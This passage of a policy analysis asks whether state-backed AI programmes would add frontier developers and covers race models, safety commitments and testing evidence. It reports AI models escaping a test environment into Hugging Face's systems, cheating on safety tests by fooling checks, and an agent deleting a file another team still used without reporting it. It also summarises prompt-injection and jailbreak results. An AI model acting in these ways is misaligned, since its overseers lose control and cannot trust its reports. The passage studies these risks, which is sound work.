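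Switzerland's Apertus has a more limited purpose. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 with its weights, training code and details of its data, so that others could inspect and reproduce it. The larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, took about 6 million GPU-hours to train, or around 6 per cent of EFAI's planned yearly allowance.

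### How China produced several developers

China is the only state whose drive for autonomy has produced several developers near the frontier. Moonshot's best open-weight model is about three months behind it, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai also train large general models.

These Chinese companies came out of private business rather than a single national programme. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba had its cloud and shopping businesses, and Moonshot began as a start-up with private investors. The government helped by funding the chip industry and supporting data centres. Chinese developers also had a huge home market without competition from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which do not offer their models there.

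Middle powers can't easily copy this. In February 2025, Alibaba alone promised to spend 380 billion yuan, then about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is more than eight times the budget of Japan's five-year plan. European and Korean developers also have to compete with American companies for customers at home, and their governments may anger Washington if they shut those companies out.

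Even with these advantages, China's developers are still behind, mostly because they don't have enough advanced chips. They would be further behind without distillation and the chips they rent abroad. A middle power would start with less money, fewer engineers and a smaller market, although it can buy Nvidia chips legally as long as the United States allows it.

### The programmes compared

The table uses CNAS's judgment that national models trained from scratch are far behind, because there is no current figure for their lag in days like the one Raschka's index gives for China. The amounts cover different periods and purposes, so they are a better guide to each programme's scale than to its rank.

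| Programme | Public money committed or budgeted | Compute | Type of model | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI | Computing time, with €800 million from private partners | 100 million GPU-hours a year | Research models with new architectures | No model yet |
| EU gigafactories | About €1 billion, of nearly €10 billion on offer | Up to 700,000 chips at the size first planned | Whatever their users train | No model of their own |
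| Germany, Next Frontier AI | €125 million | Left to the winning teams | New architectures | No model yet |
| South Korea, national model project | $390 million | At most 1,536 chips for A.X K1 | General models strong in Korean | Far behind |
| India, IndiaAI Mission | $1.2 billion for the whole mission | More than 38,000 shared chips | Models for Indian languages | Far behind |
| Japan, new national company | $2.5 billion in the first budget, including robotics and data | Not announced | General model with a trillion weights | No model yet |
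| United Arab Emirates, Falcon and K2 | No total published | One gigawatt planned, run by OpenAI and Oracle | Open-weight general and Arabic models | Far behind |
| Canada, support for Cohere | Up to C$240 million | Capacity in a CoreWeave data centre | Models for business and government | Behind the best open-weight models |
| Britain, Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | About 5,400 chips in Isambard-AI | No national general model | No model of its own |
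| Switzerland, Apertus | Mostly time on a public supercomputer | 6 million GPU-hours for the larger version | Open multilingual model | Far behind |
| China, several companies | $47 billion chip fund, none of it for models | Just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute | General models, many with open weights | 93 days for the best open-weight model |

### How many new frontier developers by 2030

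There will probably be no frontier AI developers outside the United States and China. A reasonable guess at the chance of at least one is around one in five, and the most plausible candidates are a European company built around Mistral or a Gulf developer with access to a very large data centre. Two or more would be surprising, because they would be competing for the same researchers, chips and customers.

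Chinese developers could reach the frontier sooner if they had more chips. That would change the balance between the two leading countries, but it would not add a new organisation, since these companies already exist.

More countries could have a fast follower. Mistral, the Japanese company, a South Korean winner and an Emirati developer might each stay about a year behind the frontier, though the cost will rise quickly. Suppose the most expensive training run now costs $500 million. If that record cost doubles every year, it will reach $4 billion by late 2029, and a developer one year behind would pay about 12 per cent of that, or $480 million, for its own final run. If the record cost instead grows 3.5-fold each year, it will reach $21 billion, and the follower would pay about 7 per cent of that, or $1.5 billion.

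South Korea's current budget could not cover even the cheaper of these runs. Japan's could, but the final run is only part of a developer's costs. Several programmes that look like fast followers today will therefore fall further behind unless their governments keep raising the budget or their companies find many more customers.

The easiest way to raise the number would be to concentrate money that governments already plan to spend. If the EU filled its seven gigafactories and gave most of the capacity to one developer, that developer would have a real chance of training a model close to the frontier. It would need far more money to keep up afterwards. A long cut-off aimed at allies might persuade governments to provide that money, since they would find it harder to call the danger hypothetical.

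A state could also acquire frontier expertise from an existing developer. For example, a Gulf fund with tens of billions of dollars could try to take control of a struggling American developer or hire away much of its staff. The American government could block the purchase but would find it harder to stop the researchers from leaving.

Chip supply could change the number in either direction. If the United States refused licences to a promising project, the likely number would fall back to zero. If China began exporting good AI chips in large quantities, a country could build a big cluster with China's permission instead of America's.

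The leaders might also slow down. If power shortages or nervous investors kept them from expanding, a developer with steady public funding could catch up on a smaller budget than Leicht's.

A new architecture could enable many more developers to build frontier models at once. If one of the laboratories looking for alternatives to current architectures found one that needed a hundredth of the compute, EFAI's 11,400 chips could do as much training as more than a million can today. The leaders would probably stay ahead, but dozens of countries could afford to train a model as capable as today's best.

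## How the number of competitors affects caution

A new frontier developer gives existing developers another rival, and developers under pressure may cut back on testing and safeguards to move faster. Researchers have modeled this problem mathematically since at least 2013. In most of these models, more competitors mean more risk, but the effect depends a good deal on how close the newcomer gets to the leader and how much each developer minds losing.

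### The race model of 2013

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because the race is over.

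A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning safely. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as the win is safe, and if it is 1, the team finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the second team lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. To win instead, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which makes victory worth about *s* − Δ. It will leave the leader alone as long as

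(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the second team to overtake it. It therefore sets its safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity were 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.6.

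More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two tend to be closer together. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, the average lead with *n* teams is 2/(*n* + 1). That is two-thirds for two teams, but only a third for five. With an enmity of 1, averaging the risk over all possible leads gives

1 − 2/(*n* + 1) + 1/((*n* + 1) × 2ⁿ)

For two teams this is 1 − 0.667 + 0.083, or about 42 per cent. The other rows of this table come from the paper's formulas for teams that know less.

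| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Five teams | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every team's capability | 42 per cent | 67 per cent | 82 per cent |
| Only its own capability | 33 per cent | 67 per cent | 82 per cent |
| No team's capability, including its own | 0 per cent | 60 per cent | 80 per cent |

Keeping teams from knowing where they stand in the race improves safety most when there are only two of them. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to drop its precautions. If it doesn't know where either team stands, it has to weigh a small gain in its chance of winning against a definite loss of safety.

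More teams generally add risk, but a few extra teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skimping on safety gains little. If capabilities range from 0 to 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams, about 3 per cent with three or four, and 4.0 per cent with five. In this case mainly the weaker teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win a larger race. But extra rivals also make each team less careful, and with ten teams the risk is 34 per cent.

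Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the best way to change the number of teams is usually to encourage some to merge. On that view, one joint project by the middle powers would be safer than several national projects of the same quality.

The percentages are useful only for comparison. Nobody has measured enmity or the real spread of capabilities, and the model assumes that a winner with no precautions always causes a disaster.

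### An entrant's distance from the frontier

When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader decides how cautious to be based only on its gap to the second team, so a newcomer further back doesn't affect its choice. The table shows a race with an enmity of 1 in which the leader has a capability of 1.2 and the second team 0.9.

| Entrant's capability | Who leads | Lead over the next team | Chance of disaster |
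|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | The original leader | 0.3 | 70 per cent |
| 0.6 | The original leader | 0.3 | 70 per cent |
| 1.1 | The original leader | 0.1 | 90 per cent |
| 1.8 | The entrant | 0.6 | 40 per cent |

An entrant that jumped far ahead of everyone would make the race safer, because it could take more precautions and still stay ahead. No national programme can do that. The realistic danger is that a national programme ends up just behind the current leader or just ahead of it.

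A lead of 1 in the model equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. Suppose this would save a real developer six months. A developer with a three-month lead would then take half of the full precautions if enmity were 1, and could ignore any rival more than six months behind. Most national programmes will at best produce a fast follower about a year behind, so on these assumptions they would not affect the leader's caution.

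It is uncertain how much precautions slow developers down, but one recent case allows a rough estimate for monitoring. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its compute costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's compute has been doubling roughly every six months, so even if the extra cost applied to all its work, about seven weeks of growth would make up for it. Other precautions, such as holding back a finished model or deciding not to train one, could cause a much longer delay.

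The 2013 model gives every team the same enmity, which is unrealistic for states. If enmities differ, the same reasoning applies to each rival separately, and the leader's safety is the lowest value of Δ/*e* among them. A friendly rival 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.3 would let the leader be completely safe. A hostile rival 0.6 behind with an enmity of 1 would limit the leader's safety to 0.6, despite being twice as far behind.

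American officials talk about China as if enmity were high. According to Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A French or Canadian developer would probably worry Washington less than a Chinese one equally close in capability. The June 2026 cut-off also gave allies a reason to mind an American victory more than before.

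How much another developer adds to the risk also depends on how many are already at the frontier. In the model, with an enmity of 1 and capabilities from 0 to 2, a third team raises the risk from 42 to 53 per cent, while a sixth raises it from 67 to 72 per cent. Since there are already about half a dozen serious competitors, one more would reduce the leaders' caution less than the second or third did. The new developer could still have an accident of its own, but the model only includes accidents caused by the winning team.

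### When a laggard gambles

In the 2013 model, the most capable team always wins if capabilities are public, so the others never get to take their risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that can still win when they are behind. In its model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, and in each period they can deploy it or wait until they understand it better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states.

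Whether the state that is behind gambles depends on its enmity multiplied by how well its present technology works:

- If the product is very low, neither state deploys until it can do so safely.
- At middling values, the laggard waits until it catches up. Both states then deploy a moderately risky version, so a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader.
- At high values, the laggard deploys before it understands the technology. A close race is then safer, because a state that has caught up can get the same performance with less risk.

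These results come from particular assumed values for how dangerous each version is, but a wide range of other values gave a similar pattern.

A national programme would be most likely to gamble on safety when it was close enough to have a chance of winning but too far behind to win safely. The leader might respond by deploying early, to end the race before the laggard caused a disaster. Stafford and colleagues doubt that Britain would cut safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but think Russia might. By that standard, most of the middle powers now funding AI are unlikely to gamble. The risk would be greater if a government facing an election had spent $100 billion on a project that was still six months behind.

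The effect of adding a third state depends on the level of enmity and the quality of the laggards' technology. A single leader with two laggards is safest when enmity is fairly low or the laggards' technology is poor, while a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and their technology is good. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either. The researchers still suspect that more competitors would usually add risk, because each would have less hope of winning by waiting.

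Volunteers in a laboratory game behaved somewhat as the theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's last move. The game can't reproduce the pressures on a government or a large company, but it supports the idea that falling behind changes behaviour as well as incentives.

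### Models from 2026

Gan (2026) examines the number of developers directly in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which considers a period when AI takes over more and more AI research. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Spending more improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every developer.

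A developer agrees to another month's delay only if the delay would cut the industry's total risk by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much arriving early improves a developer's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Adding developers raises the first term because each one counts only one *N*th of the risk it creates, and raises the second because there are more competitors to take the prize from. In Gan's example, the required reduction is 5.0 per cent a month with two developers, 8.3 per cent with three and 10.6 per cent with four.

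| Developers | Compute spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11 per cent | 28 months | 53 per cent |
| Three | 50 per cent | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| Four or five | 95 per cent | 15 months | 81 per cent |
| Three, if arriving early matters half as much | 8 per cent | 29 months | 49 per cent |
| Three, with one speed set for all | 0.06 per cent | 69 months | 6 per cent |

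Gan took the 75 per cent figure from another group's scenario, so the table is not a forecast. The comparison between rows is more informative. Halving the value of an early arrival reduces the risk slightly more than removing one of the three developers does.

The table also assumes that adding a developer does not make the industry more dangerous at a given speed. If each developer brings its own risk, developers may slow down as more join, but total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five developers.

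Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead divide a fixed pool of resources among firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, because a rival's disaster would hurt them anyway and they may as well try to win.

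The assumption of a fixed pool of resources fits poorly when a national programme brings new public money and builds new data centres. It fits better when a newcomer hires researchers and buys chips that the existing developers would otherwise have used. Leicht's project for the middle powers would do both.

A public project that put safety ahead of speed could make private competitors more cautious, because firms respond to a credible promise of restraint by slowing down too (UChicago Harris, 2026). This is the best theoretical case for a national frontier programme on safety grounds, but the government would have to accept slower progress. A government that wants its own model because it fears being cut off from foreign ones will usually want to catch up quickly.

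When there are more competitors, one developer's restraint may also be less likely to lead others to slow down. In Gan's model with *N* developers, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer keeps without winning it. That threshold is three times with three developers and fifteen times with five. Below it, the rivals speed up, though a larger slowdown can still have some effect on them.

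Competitors need not race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low enough, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies. If the danger is moderate, the firms might race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is high, only holding back is stable. The firm behind still races to catch up, but that adds no danger as long as it stays behind.

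In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes such restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information adds danger. The results differ mostly because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut precautions, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other as they go. Frontier developers release new AI models every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to their situation. A secret national programme would therefore be worse for safety than an open one of the same ability.

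Better safety techniques don't remove the pressure either. In one of Gan's calculations, 25 per cent faster safety learning would lower the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if developers kept their old pace. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66 per cent.

### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) resembles the 2013 formula in that it commits the company to more caution when it has a lead. In the version that took effect on 8 July, this commitment covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when the company no longer believes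 it has a significant lead.

Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' precautions, with delays if necessary, when it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models has contained the risk. If a close competitor has not, neither promise applies, though the company says it would still strongly consider a pause.

A new frontier developer would weaken both promises by making a significant lead less likely and by giving Anthropic one more organisation's safeguards to verify, perhaps inside a secretive government programme. A developer a year behind would have little effect, because the promises concern only developers that have a highly capable model or soon will.

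Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did. It dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argues that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

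OpenAI added a similar clause to its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

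One careless developer is enough to trigger OpenAI's clause, so each new frontier developer could trigger it. The conditions limit how far OpenAI could go, but the company itself decides whether it has met them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face break-in, so the clause may change.

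These clauses show that two leading developers expect competition to limit their caution, but not that either has yet removed a safeguard because of a rival.

### Evidence from testing

There are signs that developers have hurried. In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to similar press reports and to safety evaluations that came only after the models' release. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

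This evidence fits the models but can't confirm them. A company might shorten its tests because it has automated them, or because it has learned which ones matter. Even if it was hurrying to beat a rival, that wouldn't show whether a sixth or seventh competitor would make it hurry more.

There is also evidence of restraint. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, even though this weakened its competitive position (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It had several close rivals at the time, and Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts roughly this behavior when firms think the danger is high. But OpenAI also warned that a developer holding back alone can fall behind, and asked for thresholds that would apply to every leading developer.

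### Objections to the race models

In the models, safety work slows the developer down and brings it no benefit. In practice, some of that work helps sell the product. A bank won't let an AI agent near its accounts if the agent sometimes invents payments, so competition for the bank's business should make agents more reliable. Anthropic also promises in its policy that if a competitor introduces a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. With more developers, someone would be more likely to find such an improvement.

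However, Anthropic would not necessarily delay a model for this, and the promise leaves out expensive protections. Customers also have less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that companies have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are widespread, delayed or hard to trace. A catastrophe caused by a stolen or uncontrollable model could be both widespread and hard to trace, so competition for customers is likely to improve reliability more than it reduces the risks in the race models.

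*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes wait to learn from a rival's early release, and that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. A national programme that copied American methods would then add more pressure than one that tried a different architecture.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing does not serve a state's own interests, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race too. A state that starts a frontier programme to feel safer could face faster and less careful rivals as a result.

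The most important objection is that there may be no single winner. Today's leading developers all have paying customers, and a company that comes second can still earn billions. The models can represent this as lower enmity between teams. In the 2013 model, with capabilities from 0 to 2 and known to everyone, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk for five teams from 67 to 45 per cent, almost as much as reducing the number of teams to two would.

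*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds uncertainty about who will win. In its model, greater uncertainty reduces what a country gains by racing against an equally capable rival that has paused. At an uncertainty of 0.1 in the model's units, racing raises the country's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. At an uncertainty of 1, the chance rises only to 54 per cent, which may not be worth a higher risk of disaster. The case for restraint is even stronger if the winner's advantage is small.

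A state that wants its own model only as insurance against losing access to American ones loses little if an American model is better, so it has little reason to skip safety tests to get ahead. A state that wants prestige, a military advantage or a large share of the profits has much more to lose by coming second, and so has more reason to skip them.

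## How safeguards vary from one developer to the next

If each frontier developer has a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year, the chance of at least one failure somewhere is about 8 per cent with four developers and 22 per cent with twelve. A serious failure might be the theft of a powerful model, a model that helps someone build a weapon, or one that escapes its developer's control. If *n* developers each fail with probability *p*, independently of one another, the chance of at least one failure is

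1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For four developers, the combined risk is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8 per cent. The 2 per cent is illustrative, because nobody has measured the true yearly risk. Twelve is also more developers than national programmes are likely to produce soon. There are roughly six today, and a seventh would raise the combined risk from 11 to 13 per cent.

That assumes the newcomer is as careful as everyone else. If a fifth developer with a 10 per cent yearly chance of failure joined the original four, the chance of at least one failure in a year would rise from 8 to 17 per cent, about as much as if five developers as careful as the original four had joined. The quality of a new developer's safeguards can therefore matter more than the number of new developers.

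### Failures with a shared cause

Developers that use the same methods, software or suppliers may fail for the same reason. Suppose each developer has a 1 per cent chance of failing alone, and there is a further 1 per cent chance that a shared flaw makes them all fail together. With twelve developers, the chance of at least one failure is 12 per cent, compared with 22 per cent if each had an independent 2 per cent risk. The average number of failures is about the same in both cases, because the shared flaw affects all twelve at once.

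When safeguards at different developers fail from shared causes, the failures are concentrated in fewer years. That is less dangerous than separate failures if a single stolen or uncontrolled model could cause a global disaster. It is more dangerous if the world could cope with one failure but not twelve together, because nobody would have a sound model to fall back on.

Cheating looks like a flaw that models from different developers share. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models broke explicit rules. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its automated monitor may miss some cases. A likely common cause is that developers train models by rewarding answers that pass a check, which also rewards models for fooling the check.

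A latecomer that distils another company's model or builds on its open weights may also inherit flaws from it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Some actions affect everyone even if only one developer takes them. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group whose members can each take such an action and honestly disagree about whether it would do good. If they all act on their own judgement, the most optimistic member decides for the group. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one mentions it at a conference.

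This can happen even if no developer is reckless. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would do 1 unit of harm, and that each developer's estimate of the effect has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 unit.

| Developers able to publish | Chance that at least one expects a benefit | Chance that their average estimate shows a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 per cent | 16 per cent |
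| 4 | 50 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 12 | 87 per cent | 0.03 per cent |

If each developer decides alone, adding developers makes it more likely that someone will mistakenly publish something harmful, but if they pool their judgements, it becomes much less likely. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore recommend that members of a group give weight to the others' views before acting. Pooling helps less when everyone shares a mistaken belief. But if publishing would do good, developers acting independently would publish sooner.

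The curse applies most clearly to open weights, because nobody can recall them. A company that releases a closed model by mistake can withdraw it, which helps if the harm takes time to appear.

New state-backed developers may well be among the optimists. Carnegie Endowment and Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawing on a June 2026 workshop, reports that cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue AI agents have not been central to debates about sovereign AI. Many governments see these dangers as remote, or as less urgent than dependence on foreign suppliers. Even after the June cut-off, the reaction abroad was mainly to the American "kill switch" rather than to what the models could do. The memo suggests that a serious cross-border incident might change this.

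### Comparing developers' safety practices

Seven researchers graded nine developers on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), using evidence up to 3 June. Scores range from 0 to 4.3. In the table, "safety framework" means a developer's rules for finding and handling dangerous abilities, and "existential safety" means its plans for keeping control of far more powerful AI.

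| Developer | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
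| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | United States | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The grades depend on what developers disclose, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little would do badly. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's questionnaire. The institute also campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. But that is one indicator of 37, and the gap between the top three and bottom three companies is very wide.

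Mistral's last place matters because it is Europe's best candidate for a frontier developer. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Mistral publish a full safety framework and finds that the company's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. Mistral has had less reason to prepare for dangerous abilities because its models are less capable than other open-weight models. That would change if European governments gave it enough compute to reach the frontier. The EU has some of the world's strictest AI rules, but the index closed before important compliance deadlines, so it can't show whether those rules will improve Mistral's practices.

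Well-funded frontier developers don't always get good grades either, as xAI's score shows. Even the best developers did poorly on existential safety, so a newcomer that copied them would still have no adequate plan for controlling much more powerful systems.

### Testing the models themselves

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how models behave. One of its tests gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

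| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 per cent |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6 to 44.1 per cent |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 per cent |
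| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 per cent |

Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon. A company's name is therefore a poor guide to a model's behaviour, and a regulator would have to test each model. Small differences near the top mean little, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Faisal notes that Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

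Developers rank differently on different safety tests. Google DeepMind made the worst model on the cheating test but the best on a test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that an agent reading it will follow them. According to the Chinese financial site East Money, 15 different attacks of this kind succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7 per cent against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 per cent against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

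Protection against deliberate misuse also varies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI estimates that defeating the safeguards of the best-protected of four leading models would cost an attacker over a hundred times as much as defeating those of the worst-protected. Attackers can try one model after another, so the weakest one matters most. But FAR.AI found that known defences existed for every weakness it exploited, so a new developer could copy much of what the leaders do.

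The evidence that open-weight models are less safe is mixed. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* found that open and closed models were broadly similar in ability and safety, except that open ones scored notably worse on biological risks. That comparison covers a wide range of models, whereas the differences Gray Swan found are among recent, more capable ones, whose failures could do more harm.

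### Kimi K3 and the safety of open weights

In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used two tests. In the first, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks, and gets credit for each stage it completes. In the second, a model attempts a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours, on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The testers gave the models initial access to the network.

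| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model | Best American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the browser flaws | 32 per cent | 24 per cent | About 76 per cent |
| Full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not reported | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The 76 per cent average comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for an attacker, so Kimi K3's one success shows only that it can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself.

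Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards that public versions of the American models have, to find the most those models could do. A criminal can therefore choose between a stronger hacking tool that often refuses to help and a weaker one that doesn't, and the joint test can't show which would be more useful.

Companies with closed models train them to refuse dangerous requests, use filters on their servers to check questions and answers, and can close suspicious accounts. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave out the filters, has no staff watching, and can usually remove the refusals with some further training.

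Developers can still take precautions before they publish a model. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company retrained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its high-risk level for biology. This test gives a better idea of the danger than checking whether the model refuses, because it accounts for determined users who would remove the refusals.

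Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the break-in of July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A defender can keep using an open-weight model when a closed one refuses a request.

### What a new state-backed developer would need

A government can order chips much more quickly than it can assemble people who know how to test and contain a frontier model. Experienced developers can also fail at containment. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to keep its own models inside a test environment, which Woodward and Rogoyski blame on human mistakes. They also argue that any organisation can practise containment on its own systems without having a frontier model. A national programme could therefore start practising years before it had a dangerous model.

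SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what evaluation staff do. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. With the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused a set of dangerous biology requests. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version that refused them all, and SecureBio finished its report four days before the public release. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the outer filters had been blocking requests that the early model would usually have answered.

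To repeat this, a new developer would need specialists who can test each layer separately, engineers who can fix a problem within days, and a manager with the authority to delay a release. Leicht's $500 billion budget for a middle-power project has no separate line for these roles.

Some countries already have people who could help, in government-backed safety institutes. Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and Canada all have one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that these institutes have spread to more countries, though progress on responsible AI is uneven. But many sovereign AI efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise, according to the Carnegie Endowment and Stanford memo, and a national developer would compete with its country's safety institute for the same few specialists.

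A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the model without its filters or account checks. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers can keep the weights on a small number of machines, require two people to approve access and cap the amount of data that leaves the building. With a cap of one megabyte a second, copying a model that size over the network would take about a month, which gives security staff time to notice.

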